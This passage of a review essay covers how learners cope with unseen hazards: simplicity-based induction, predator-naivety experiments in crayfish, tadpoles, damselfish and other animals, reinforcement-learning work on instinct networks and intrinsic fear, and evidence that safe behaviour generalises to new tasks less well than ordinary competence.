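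Ebtekar and colleagues, writing a month later, accept that no bias can come from data alone and that simplicity depends on the language. They therefore measure simplicity relative to everything a learner can already consult, which they call its *information vantage point*. A rule is simple if a short program can produce it using that information. Their ideal learner, a version of *Solomonoff induction*, averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They prove that another predictor can beat it by a substantial margin only if that predictor's code contains information about the data beyond what the vantage point provides. No computer can run the ideal learner, and they describe the evidence that today's AI systems approximate it as preliminary.

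This partly answers the objection about language, and it fits the power cable example fairly well. "Stop for a thin black line if it might carry a current" is a long and arbitrary rule for a system that has only driving data, but a short program could find it if the system could also consult electrical safety manuals. However, the theorem shows only that the ideal learner does nearly as well as any rival that has no extra information. If all those rivals would drive over the cable, the ideal learner might too. Sterkenburg and colleagues asked for a reason to expect simple rules to be right, and the theorem doesn't give one.

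Another weakness where hazards are concerned is that Ebtekar and colleagues bound only the total loss over a whole sequence of predictions, measured in bits. If a rival predictor has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the average, the ideal learner's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. This is an excellent guarantee for most purposes, but the learner could lose all 20 bits on a single event, such as an accident, by giving it a probability of about one in a million when the rival expected it.

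## How animals respond to predators they have never met

A single event can also kill an animal, and it can't learn from its own death. AI researchers often cite animals for this reason. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, point out that death gives a learning program no direct feedback either, because the episode ends without a penalty to show what the program did wrong. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) add that a self-driving car cannot learn a task by trying random actions, because it would probably kill someone first. They argue that animals avoid much of this harm through evolved instincts.

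Some responses to danger must be in place before an animal makes a fatal mistake, but they need not be inborn. An animal can learn them from a near miss, from its parents' alarm or from the smell of an injured neighbour. Sanchez and colleagues base their system on the way young animals learn fear from their parents. To determine how much is inherited, researchers need experiments that separate ancestry from experience.

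### The right ancestors but no experience

Biologists call prey *naive* if they fail to recognise a predator or respond to it badly. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, distinguish two causes. An animal may have grown up without predators, as captive-bred animals usually do, or its ancestors may never have lived alongside the predator it now faces. A captive-bred animal that meets a predator its ancestors lived alongside lacks only experience, so its behaviour should show what it inherited.

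Red swamp crayfish evolved alongside largemouth bass, but crayfish farmers in Louisiana keep fish out by draining their ponds and filtering the water. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* (Martin, 2014) tested crayfish bought from five farms and others caught in the wild by pouring water from a bass's tank into theirs. The wild crayfish spent about 80% of the next ten minutes hiding in a piece of pipe, and in a second test they moved less. The farmed crayfish behaved as they did with clean water.

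Martin then tethered 25 crayfish of each group along the shores of five lakes. After a day, about 45% of the wild ones were left, but only 15% of the farmed ones. Predators had taken about 85% of the farmed crayfish and 55% of the wild ones, or roughly one and a half times as many farmed as wild. The paper's abstract describes this as a threefold increase in predation, but the threefold difference was in survival.

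Shared ancestry did not guarantee a response. But the species may once have had an inborn response that the farmed crayfish lost, because Martin didn't know how many generations had lived on the farms, and a habit with drawbacks, such as hiding, can disappear where there are no predators. The two groups may also have differed in diet, handling and health. As with pretraining, how new the hazard was depends on whether one counts the experience of the individual or of its lineage, since the farmed crayfish had never met bass but their ancestors had.

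Southern leopard frog tadpoles inherit a response to some predators, but not to the ones that kill the most of them. Albecker and Vance-Chalcraft (2015), in *Mismatched anti-predator behavioral responses in predator-naïve larval anurans*, collected freshly laid eggs, hatched them in clean water and put the tadpoles into tanks with one of six local predators. In half the tanks the predator was caged, so the researchers could watch the tadpoles' reactions, and in the other half it was free to hunt. The tadpoles hid from the two fish, bluegill sunfish and pirate perch, but not from newts, crayfish, dragonfly larvae or fishing spiders. The newts and crayfish were the deadliest, leaving only 40% and 45% of the tadpoles alive after 20 hours.

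Every caged predator had eaten five tadpoles, so the smell of dead tadpoles can't explain why only the fish caused hiding. One possible explanation is that fish have been deadly to frogs for much of the frogs' evolutionary history, even though other predators dominate most of the temporary ponds in the area today. Another is that fish killed fewer tadpoles because the tadpoles hid from them. Either way, the tadpoles had no visible defence against the two deadliest predators in the experiment. But the researchers measured only hiding and depth in the water, so they could have missed a subtler reaction.

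### Learning one predator and recognising others

Lemon damselfish start with less inborn knowledge of predators. The young drift in open water, then settle on a coral reef, where predators kill about 60% of them within two days. They do have an inborn reaction to the chemicals that injured damselfish release. If they smell these chemicals together with an unfamiliar fish, they learn to treat that fish as dangerous.

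In *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators*, Mitchell, Chivers and colleagues (2015) taught young damselfish that the moon wrasse, which had been fed fish, was a predator. They then tested the damselfish with the odours of species they had never met. The damselfish fed less when they smelled a predator from the same genus as the moon wrasse, and reacted more weakly to a less closely related predator. They ignored non-predators from the same family that had eaten squid. The damselfish had generalised to unfamiliar predators related to the wrasse, but they also ignored the dottyback, a predator on the same fish diet that is only distantly related to the wrasse.

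When the researchers swapped the diets, the damselfish made two more kinds of error. They reacted to a harmless wrasse that had eaten fish, and ignored a predatory one that had eaten squid. In a third experiment, damselfish that had learned to recognise a squid-fed moon wrasse as a predator reacted only to squid-fed species. Evidently they did not innately treat a diet of fish as a sign of danger. They reacted to anything that smelled like a relative of the known predator and had eaten the same food.

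This is a good rule on a natural reef, where a species' diet usually matches its habits. But it relies on resemblance, so it fails when the cues come in an unusual combination or the new predator is unrelated to the familiar one. The experiments measured feeding, so they don't show how much the rule would improve survival.

Which predators an animal will treat as similar is also hard to predict. Thapa, Crane and colleagues (2024), in *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment*, taught wood frog tadpoles to fear the odour of either young or adult predators, then tested them with the other life stage. A diving beetle rebuilds its body as it matures, but tadpoles that had learned to fear one stage also feared the other. Young and adult tiger salamanders look more alike, yet the tadpoles treated the two stages as unrelated, probably because the salamander's skin and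 waste products change as it matures.

### Predators that are new to the whole species

The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, evolved without mammalian predators. It nests on the ground, and its mating calls are easy to locate. By 2018, when Carthey and Blumstein published *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, introduced mammals had helped to reduce the species to 126 birds. The kakapo is the classic case for the *prey naivety hypothesis*, which holds that prey will not recognise a new predator if neither they nor their ancestors have had relevant experience of it.

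Blumstein (2006) proposed the *multi-predator hypothesis* in *The Multipredator Hypothesis and the Evolutionary Persistence of Antipredator Behavior* to explain why some animals still respond to predators that disappeared long ago. Most prey have several predators, and an animal that could evade only one of them would soon die. He therefore expects the genes for different defences to lie close together and be inherited together. If so, one remaining predator may be enough to preserve the defences against the missing ones. Researchers sometimes apply the hypothesis too broadly.

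The evidence for this is suggestive. Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island in South Australia had lost their ground predators but still faced birds of prey, and they continued to adjust their watchfulness to group size. Those in New Zealand lost this habit after as little as 130 years without any predators. Blumstein admits that living on an island may itself affect the behaviour, and that precise genetic evidence for the package is lacking.

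*Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* compares woylies, small Australian marsupials, in two fenced reserves. Their defensive traits declined over 12 years in one reserve but showed no detectable decline after seven years in the other, where a native predator called the chuditch still hunted. The second reserve was also larger and perhaps had less competition for food, so the predator may not fully explain the difference.

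The multi-predator hypothesis is about remembering old predators, so Carthey and Blumstein rely on two other ideas to explain first encounters with new ones. The *archetype hypothesis* is that prey recognise a new predator if it belongs to a familiar type. According to the *labelling hypotheses*, prey use general signs of danger, such as large forward-facing eyes, the sulphurous smell of digested meat, or novelty itself.

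| Hypothesis | Prediction for a new predator that resembles a familiar one | Prediction for a predator unlike any before |
|---|---|---|
| Prey naivety | Recognition only if earlier experience applies | No recognition |
| Multi-predator | No direct prediction, though general wariness may persist | No direct prediction, though general wariness may persist |
| Archetype | Recognition, with a risk of overreacting | No recognition |
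| Labelling | Recognition if it carries a general sign of danger | Recognition if it carries a general sign of danger, but perhaps the wrong response |

Even if prey recognise a new predator, they may not survive it. Carthey and Blumstein describe four levels of naivety, and the animal fails to notice the threat only at the first. At the second it responds in the wrong way, for example by freezing in front of a predator that hunts by scent. At the third it responds correctly but not well enough, perhaps because the predator is faster. At the fourth it overreacts and hides for so long that it goes hungry.

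Some native Australian lizards respond to the smell of introduced mammals. Webster, Massaro and colleagues (2018), in *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues*, caught 17 skinks and 27 geckos and let them choose between two arms of a maze, both containing insects. When one arm smelled of a predator's droppings, the skinks ate there in 10% of trials, compared with 46% in the unscented arm. For the geckos, the figures were 40% and 75%. The smell of cats and foxes, which people introduced about 150 years ago, deterred the lizards at least as much as the smell of the native dingo and quoll. Kangaroo droppings had no clear effect.

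The researchers had expected the lizards to be naive to cats and foxes. They suggest that the lizards may recognise mammalian predators in general, which would be impressive generalisation. But 150 years is at least 50 generations of geckos and 150 of skinks, so natural selection may have produced a specific response. The lizards also came from places where cats and foxes are common, so they may have learned from experience. Or they may have been avoiding parasites in the droppings rather than predators.

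The largest body of evidence against lasting naivety also comes from prey chosen because they already lived with the predator. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) combined 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammal. The animals were about equally wary of the scents of native and introduced predators, however distantly related the introduced predator was to the native ones. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (2024) reports a similar result for foxes. Wallach and colleagues accept that short-term naivety is well supported. Their result shows that survivors and their descendants become about as wary of new predators as of native ones, sometimes quickly. Burrowing bettongs, which are small marsupials, became warier within 18 months of exposure to cats. The result provides little evidence about how prey behave when they first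 meet a new predator.

### Looming as a general sign of danger

*Looming*, the rapid expansion of an approaching object's image, is the best candidate for an inborn cue that covers truly new hazards. It depends on geometry rather than on what the object is. An object of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *w/d*, in radians. If it approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of about *wv/d*². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width and gives *d/v*, the time left until impact.

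A hawk half a metre wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 10 metres a second, spans 0.05 radians of an animal's view, and its image grows by 0.05 radians a second. Dividing the size of the image by its rate of growth gives the time until the hawk arrives, which is one second. A lorry 2.5 metres wide, 25 metres away and approaching at 25 metres a second, spans 0.1 radians and grows by 0.1 radians a second, so it will also arrive in one second. An animal that responds to this ratio can dodge a lorry even though no lorry ever threatened its ancestors.

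Fruit flies have neurons, called LPLC2, that respond to looming. Each has four branches, which receive signals about motion up, down, left and right. The branches are arranged so that the neuron responds best when edges move outwards from the centre of its view. More than 200 of these neurons feed into the large nerve fibres that make the fly jump and take off.

In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features* (2022), Zhou, Li and colleagues tested whether the task of detecting collisions could explain this design. They built small networks with the same four kinds of motion input and a similar field of view. They trained the networks on simulated objects that hit the observer, missed it, moved away or rotated around it, without using any recordings from flies. Some networks learned filters that closely resembled the LPLC2 neurons. These networks also matched the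 neurons' responses to many patterns absent from the training data, such as expanding bars.

Other networks learned the reverse arrangement, responding to motion towards the centre. Such a unit can still detect objects that come from the side. A single inward unit did better than a single outward one, and with enough units both designs detected simulated collisions almost perfectly. The task and the anatomy together therefore didn't determine which design a network learned. The form of the network's response also mattered. When the researchers treated inhibitory signals differently and used 256 units, nearly 90% of solutions were of the outward type.

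The study shows that training can produce a detector much like one that evolved, provided that the designers supply a suitable architecture and plenty of labelled collisions. It doesn't show that the animal's detector evolved in the same way. Every network had also trained on collisions, so the hazard was a familiar one in new settings. However general looming is, it reveals only things that approach. It would not help a tadpole detect a dragonfly larva lying in wait, or a car detect a live cable on the road.

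### Snake fear and readiness to learn

Snakes are the usual example of a specific inborn fear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), an earlier paper on instinct networks, describes six-month-old infants as having a "congenital fear" of spiders and snakes, citing a 2017 study by Hoehl and others. That is a strong description, because infants can learn a good deal in six months and a reaction to a picture or an object is not necessarily fear.

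The evidence for inheritance is much better in some animals. Blumstein reports that California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes more than 70,000 years after their population was cut off from the snakes. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* adds that the squirrels' resistance to venom changed much faster than their behaviour.

Blumstein cites a 1993 study by Masataka in which squirrel monkeys that had never seen a snake were afraid of snakes only if they had grown up eating live food. Diet shouldn't matter if the fear were fully formed at birth, and neither group should have been afraid if the fear had to be learned from snakes. The monkeys may inherit a way of recognising snakes that some related experience must first activate, an arrangement that Carthey and Blumstein call a "recoverable template". But monkeys used to handling live prey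 may instead have learned to be careful with small moving animals in general, and this result alone can't show which explanation is right.

On this view, an animal inherits a readiness to learn certain fears quickly rather than the fears themselves. The damselfish are a clearer case than the monkeys, because they react to injured damselfish without training and use that reaction to learn about predators. This readiness can apparently survive long isolation from predators. Pupfish in the deserts of the south-western United States have lived for about 10,000 years in springs with few or no predatory fish. *Acquired predator recognition via epidermal alarm cues but not dietary alarm cues* reports that they could still learn to recognise a predator from the smell of injured pupfish skin, though not from traces of pupfish the predator had eaten.

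An inherited teaching signal is more flexible than an inherited ability to recognise specific predators, because it works for a predator that the species has never met. However, another animal usually has to get hurt before learning can happen. The signal also fails if the new danger doesn't set it off, as would happen with a poison that kills pupfish without breaking their skin.

### What carries over to AI

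The animal evidence supports building in general cues and teaching signals rather than long lists of dangers. Engineers already use looming as a cue, and *An Angular Acceleration Based Looming Detector for Moving UAVs* describes collision detectors for drones that draw on the neurons of locusts and other animals. A teaching signal might be a reading from a damage sensor or a report of another machine's accident, which would let a robot learn about a new hazard without crashing. The damselfish show the weakness of this approach, since they learned a rule from a good signal, but the rule failed when diet and species no longer matched.

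The process that produced the animals' defences is much harder to copy. Those defences evolved through real deaths over a vast number of generations, and a carmaker can't repeat that on public roads. It can simulate accidents instead, but only with hazards that its engineers thought to include or that the simulator can produce by chance.

Evolved detectors, like other evolved defences, are also suited to past predators. Pronghorn antelope in North America still run fast enough to escape predators that went extinct in the Pleistocene, and the leopard frog tadpoles hide from fish but not from newts. The mismatch may be worse for AI because the hazards it has to recognise, such as a live cable, a forged invoice and a request for a nerve agent, have no obvious feature in common. Predators share several that prey can use to recognise them, since they approach, have eyes and smell of meat.

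Finally, a species can survive a new predator because its members differ. When the first cats arrived, some bettongs were presumably more nervous than others and raised more young. A company may run a million copies of a single model, all with the same weights and therefore much the same weaknesses, so there may be no copies that recognise a new hazard better than the rest.

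## Simulated agents with built-in instincts and with learned caution

A simulated agent can die thousands of times without real-world harm. Most research on such agents uses *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. At each step, the *agent*, a program, observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over an *episode*, one run from start to finish.

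To discover better actions, an agent has to try some that it would not normally choose. This is usually done by adding random noise to its decisions, which can be fatal near a hazard. The agent's only reason to stay alive is the reward it would miss by dying. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with trained agents in a predator-avoidance maze. The agents readily risked "death" for small gains in efficiency, while the mice assessed the danger and avoided it. The agents planned safer paths after the researchers added two mechanisms that encourage caution.

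*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways a test can differ from training. In *task generalisation*, only the reward changes, as when a robot is given a new destination. In *dynamics generalisation*, only the environment's response to actions changes, as when the floor becomes slippery. Neither change necessarily introduces a new hazard, since a robot with a new destination may face the same crevasses as before. Nearly all the experiments below change the task or the layout but keep the same hazards, so at most they test how agents handle known hazards in new settings.

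### An instinct that evolves and then stays fixed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* divides an agent into two neural networks that receive the same observations. The policy network learns during the agent's life, and the instinct network does not. They produce each movement together:

1. The instinct network outputs an action of its own, *a*ᵢ, and a suppression signal, *s*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement.
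2. The policy network proposes an action, *a*ₚ, which includes random noise.
3. The program multiplies the policy's action by *s* and the instinct's action by 1 − *s*.
4. The agent carries out the sum, *s* × *a*ₚ + (1 − *s*) × *a*ᵢ.

A suppression signal of 1, despite the name, leaves the policy in full control, and a signal of 0 gives full control to the instinct. Suppose the policy proposes moving 0.08 to the right, towards a hazard, and the instinct network outputs a signal of 0.25 and an action of 0.1 to the left. The agent then moves 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.055, or 0.055 to the left.

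Evolution set the instinct's weights. In each generation, 480 agents practised reaching four goals on a flat surface with four hazardous zones. They could sense the zones but not the goals, so they had to work out the current goal from the reward. Reinforcement learning updated the policy network as they practised. The best tenth of the agents then became parents, and their offspring inherited randomly altered copies of the instinct and of the policy's starting weights, but nothing the parents had learned. An agent's score included a penalty of 10 for every step in a hazardous zone, even during practice, so evolution favoured agents that learned safely.

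The researchers then gave the best agents about 4,000 steps of practice and one learning update. The table shows average scores over 20 repetitions. Scores closer to zero mean the agents got closer to the goals.

| Agent | Score for approaching the goals | Steps in hazardous zones |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, with no instinct network at any stage | −11.3 | 0.03 |
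| Evolved policy and instinct, instinct then switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary learner with no evolution | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The agents that evolved without an instinct network were just as safe as those that had one, but they couldn't reach the goals consistently. The separate instinct therefore helped agents reach goals without getting hurt, rather than making them safer. It also depended partly on the policy it had evolved alongside, whose starting weights held much of the agent's caution. The paper concludes that the instinct can steer even a random policy away from hazards, but that combination still entered them 33.4 times.

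The test included no new hazard, because the agents' ancestors had already been scored during evolution on the same four goals, with the zones in the same places. Like the farmed crayfish when they first met bass, each agent was new to a danger that its ancestors had faced.

### Moving the instinct to another task

In their 2021 follow-up, Grbic and Risi replaced evolution with a more efficient procedure and tested the instinct on tasks it had not trained for. Using Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, they first trained a policy to reach a goal with no hazards present. Then they froze that policy, added 24 hazardous zones, and trained an instinct network to keep the agent out of them. The frozen policy kept steering the agent into the zones, which provided plenty of data for training the instinct network.

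An instinct that blocked every movement would be perfectly safe and completely useless, so the instinct's reward also had to discourage it from interfering:

*reward* = (1 − *hH*) × *m* × *r* × *D*

Here *m* is the share of control left to the policy, *r* is the reward for getting closer to the goal, and *h* is 1 in a hazardous zone and 0 elsewhere. *H* and *D* are constants, which the researchers set to 100 and 15 after a search. If *m* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.01, the total reward is 0.12 for a safe step and −11.88 for the same step inside a hazard. The formula as printed is flawed, because it rewards an agent that enters a hazard while moving away from the goal, when *r* is negative. This may not have mattered much, because the frozen policy was good at heading for the goal.

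The researchers then combined the instinct with an untrained policy on two new tasks. One was to press the correct button among four, with eight hazards in random positions, and the other was to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. Unlike the evolved instinct, this one received the policy's intended action as an input, because it had to work with a policy it had never been paired with.

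In ten training runs on the button task, each about 64 million steps long, the instinct-guided agent had a median of 608 collisions per run, or roughly one per 100,000 steps. An agent that learned the first task without an instinct network and then moved to the new task had many more collisions, though fewer than an agent that started from scratch. On the box task, the instinct prevented nearly all collisions. The final rewards were similar, except on the button task, where the instinct-guided agent moved more carefully and scored slightly lower.

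The comparison with the transferred agent is the most informative. It suggests that what an agent learns about hazards is more useful when stored in a separate, frozen network, where neither noise nor further training can alter it. But the agent collided freely with hazards while the instinct was being trained, and those collisions are not counted. The instinct is therefore innate only in the sense that it was pretrained.

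These were known hazards in new settings. The agent had a separate set of sensors for hazardous zones, which gave the same kind of reading in every task and would not have registered another type of danger. Safety Gym also has moving dangers, which would have been a natural test of a new kind of hazard, but Grbic and Risi used only stationary zones.

### Evolving what to fear

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated animals that inherited only their likes and dislikes, whereas an instinct network inherits actions. Every newborn started with a random neural network and learned all its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The prey and predators lived in a square world with food for the prey. They used up energy as they moved and reproduced when they had enough energy.

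A prey animal's reward had four parts: food eaten, effort spent, nearness to other prey and nearness to predators. Each part had a weight that passed from parent to offspring with small random changes. The predator part was 0.1 × *w* × *p*, where *w* is the inherited weight and *p* rises from 0, when no predator is in range, to 1 on contact. With a weight of −20, an animal loses one unit of reward at every step when *p* is 0.5. The animal still has to learn how to escape, but the inherited weight gives it a reason to. With a weight of +20, it is rewarded for being near predators.

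Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times. Each run lasted about 10 million steps and covered nearly 500 generations of prey. In three runs, most of the prey evolved a negative weight for predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. In the other two, attraction to predators was more common. Prey in those two runs had also evolved a strong attraction to each other, and the researchers suggest that living in groups had made individual escape less necessary.

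In one of the three fearful runs, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. Members of one formed larger groups, while those of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply from predators. The fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the other. In separate runs with predators that could catch prey over a wider angle, fear became stronger.

Fear did not evolve when the researchers replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. Each fall drained 10 units of energy, a serious loss for an animal that needed 20 to 30 to reproduce. Yet the animals evolved an attraction to the pits in all five reported runs; in two other runs, they died out. The researchers suspect the attraction evolved because food collected around the pits, which made the risk worth taking, and some animals survived three or four falls.

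Unlike the predators, the pits didn't move or multiply, were less deadly and had food around them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It does show that evolution can favour an attraction to something harmful if approaching it is beneficial on average. A designer who evolves an agent's rewards in simulation could get the same result.

The experiment also leaves out the problem of recognising danger. The reward formula has separate terms for predators and prey, so the simulation labels each object before an animal reacts to it. Only the animals' response to the label "predator", as good or bad, had to evolve. Predators were new to each newborn, but its ancestors had lived among them, and no new kind of predator ever arrived. If one had, these animals would have feared it only if the simulation labelled it a predator.

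### Fear learned from accidents and from warnings

Agents can also learn fear within a lifetime, but they can forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that use a *deep Q-network*, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action and typically trains on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, it stops falling, and records of its earlier falls gradually drop out of the store. The network then forgets the danger, and the agent falls again.

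The researchers demonstrated this with a simple game in which an agent moves left or right on a hill. The agent earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge just past the highest point. It soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it switched to always moving right and died.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, is a second network that predicts the probability that a catastrophe is near. Whenever the agent dies, the program permanently stores the last few states before the death as dangerous, and stores the earlier ones as safe. The second network learns to tell the two groups apart. When the main network updates its estimate of an action's value, it aims for

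*reward* + *best estimated future value* − *λF*

where *F* is the predicted probability of catastrophe in the next state and *λ* sets the strength of the fear. In the hill game, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

In a second game, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, some agents kept failing when the fear network learned only from the last few states before a fall, because by then it was too late to correct the cart. The researchers therefore extended the danger zone to 20 steps. The method also increased the score in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. It reduced deaths in Asteroids, but deaths changed little in Seaquest.

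Lipton and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate fear network reduces the average reward by at most *λε* if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most *ε*. With *λ* = 40 and *ε* = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee is much weaker when good performance requires staying close to danger, as in their example of a robot barber.

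None of these games tested the agent on a new hazard. Intrinsic fear is a way of remembering known hazards, because the agent had to die before it could learn what to fear, and someone had to specify which events counted as catastrophes.

Sanchez and colleagues tried to make an agent learn to avoid a danger without having to die from it first. The agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the road ended the episode without a penalty. Before training, the researchers gave a memory network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of an agent moving safely. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples. If the resemblance to the dangerous ones exceeded a threshold, the agent received a negative reward.

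An ordinary agent lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. An agent with fear averaged 129 steps with a low threshold, which triggers fear easily, 135 with a medium one, and 108 with a high one. An earlier design, which compared single images instead of sequences, averaged only 61 steps. It gave the agent a constant small punishment, so the agent did best by going into the road to end the episode as soon as possible.

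Even the better versions almost never reached the goal. Their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an existing method that began with a known good policy. Their longer survival is a modest achievement, since an agent that stood still would have lasted all 150 steps. The examples let the agent learn about the road without first stepping into it, but they showed the same danger that it later faced, so this was a known hazard seen from new positions.

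### Learned caution in new layouts

An agent may avoid every hazard in training because it has memorised where the hazards are. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using small grids that each contained a goal and one square of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. It trained on a limited number of layouts and then had a single attempt at each new one. The researchers counted entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

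Standard deep Q-networks trained on 1,000 layouts still walked into the lava in some new ones. Lava looked the same in every layout, so the agents were failing to avoid a known hazard in a new but very simple setting. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 layouts, so enough variety in training can solve the problem in a tiny world.

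Two changes reduced the catastrophes considerably. One was an *ensemble* of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. The agent followed their average estimate, which helped when only one of them made a dangerous mistake. The other was a *blocking classifier*, which learned from training which actions had led straight into lava. If it rated the agent's preferred action too risky, the agent tried its next choice, and the episode ended if no acceptable action remained. With more than 100 training layouts, an agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than one without it, probably because of false alarms.

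The researchers then used a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Neither a majority vote among the five agents nor an average of their policies significantly reduced deaths on new levels. The researchers suspect the cause is the delay between the mistake and the death. In the grids, the two are one step apart, but in CoinRun the agent may make its mistake when it jumps and land in the lava several steps later, unable to turn back in mid-air. Lipton and colleagues had the same problem with the falling pole. A blocking classifier that acts only at the last step would not help with such delayed dangers either.

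The ensemble was still useful as an alarm. Kenton and colleagues predicted deaths using the five agents' average estimate of future reward and how much those estimates varied. After training on 10 levels, including this variation improved predictions one step ahead, though that leaves a person little time to keep the agent out of the lava. It helped less for deaths up to ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

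### Why safety may transfer less well than skill

The failures in these studies might be due to poor training methods. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty is inherent to safety, because the safe way to carry out a task can change much more from one task to the next than the ordinary way does. For example, a small change of destination may hardly alter the direct route but move the safe route to the other side of a building.

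They measure this with a *Lipschitz constant*, which is the greatest steepness of a function. For a function *f*, it is the largest value that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| / |*x* − *y*|

can take for any two different inputs *x* and *y*. Here the input is a description of a task and the output is the best *controller*, a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a new task is 0.05 away from the nearest one in training. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the best controllers for the two tasks differ by at most 0.1. If it is 200, they may differ by 10, and knowing one says little about the other.

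The theory concerns systems in which the next state depends linearly on the current state, the agent's action and an outside disturbance. The ordinary controller is best when disturbances are random and independent, while the safe controller is best against the worst possible series of disturbances of limited total strength.

A system with a single variable shows why the safe controller can be more sensitive to the task. Suppose a machine is pushed off its target, and a tenth of each deviation carries over to the next step. If the pushes are random, this carryover adds only about 1% to the average squared deviation, so the ordinary controller gains little by correcting it. If an adversary pushes the same way every time, the carryover accumulates and raises the squared deviation by about 23%, so the safe controller gains far more by correcting it.

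The task specifies how much a deviation matters compared with the effort of correcting it. If deviations don't matter, neither controller does anything. Suppose the penalty on squared effort is 1 and each unit of effort moves the machine by one unit. When the penalty on squared deviation rises from 0 to 0.05, the ordinary controller starts correcting about 0.5% of each deviation, while the safe one starts correcting about 5.6%, more than ten times as much.

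Slutzky and colleagues prove a general version for systems with many variables. Under certain conditions,

*L*(safe) ≥ *α*³ / [‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)] × *L*(ordinary)

where *L* is the Lipschitz constant. ‖*A*‖ measures how strongly a state carries over to the next step, ‖*B*‖ how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ how cheap effort is. The factor *α*, between 0 and 1, is larger when all three effects are strongest in the same direction. With *α* = 0.9, ‖*B*‖ = 0.5 and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ = 1, the multiplier is 0.243/‖*A*‖. If ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, the safe map is at least 4.9 times as steep as the ordinary one.

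But if ‖*A*‖ is 0.3, the multiplier is only 0.81, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe map is steeper. The researchers also made numerical estimates for randomly generated systems, and the safe map was consistently steeper even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold. A steep map doesn't guarantee poor generalisation, and the researchers rely on earlier theory to connect the two.

They then trained networks to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one in three settings. The first was the linear system. In the second, a simulated four-rotor drone flew to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to cope with hostile gusts whose force reached up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The student network trained on 30 target positions and was tested on 10 new ones.

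In the third setting, Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, filled in customer records through a simulated web browser. Its teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules. For example, the rules required the teacher to notify the user before saving personal data, and to warn the user before entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits or a clearly fake email address. Llama never saw the rules and had to learn them from the teacher's actions on 24 kinds of task. The researchers then tested it on six other kinds.

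| Setting and teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear system, safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter, ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter, coping with gusts | 0.7 | 194 |
| Language model, ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Language model, safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 145 corresponds to a typical difference of about 12% of the size of the teacher's action, and an error of 25 to about 5%. For the language model, the error is the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's. All errors were measured on new examples, even for the familiar tasks.

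Students of safe and ordinary teachers consistently did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the students of safe teachers did much worse on new ones. The language model's error rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the ordinary one. This is good evidence that a developer can't infer safe behaviour on new tasks from competence on those tasks or from safe behaviour on familiar ones.

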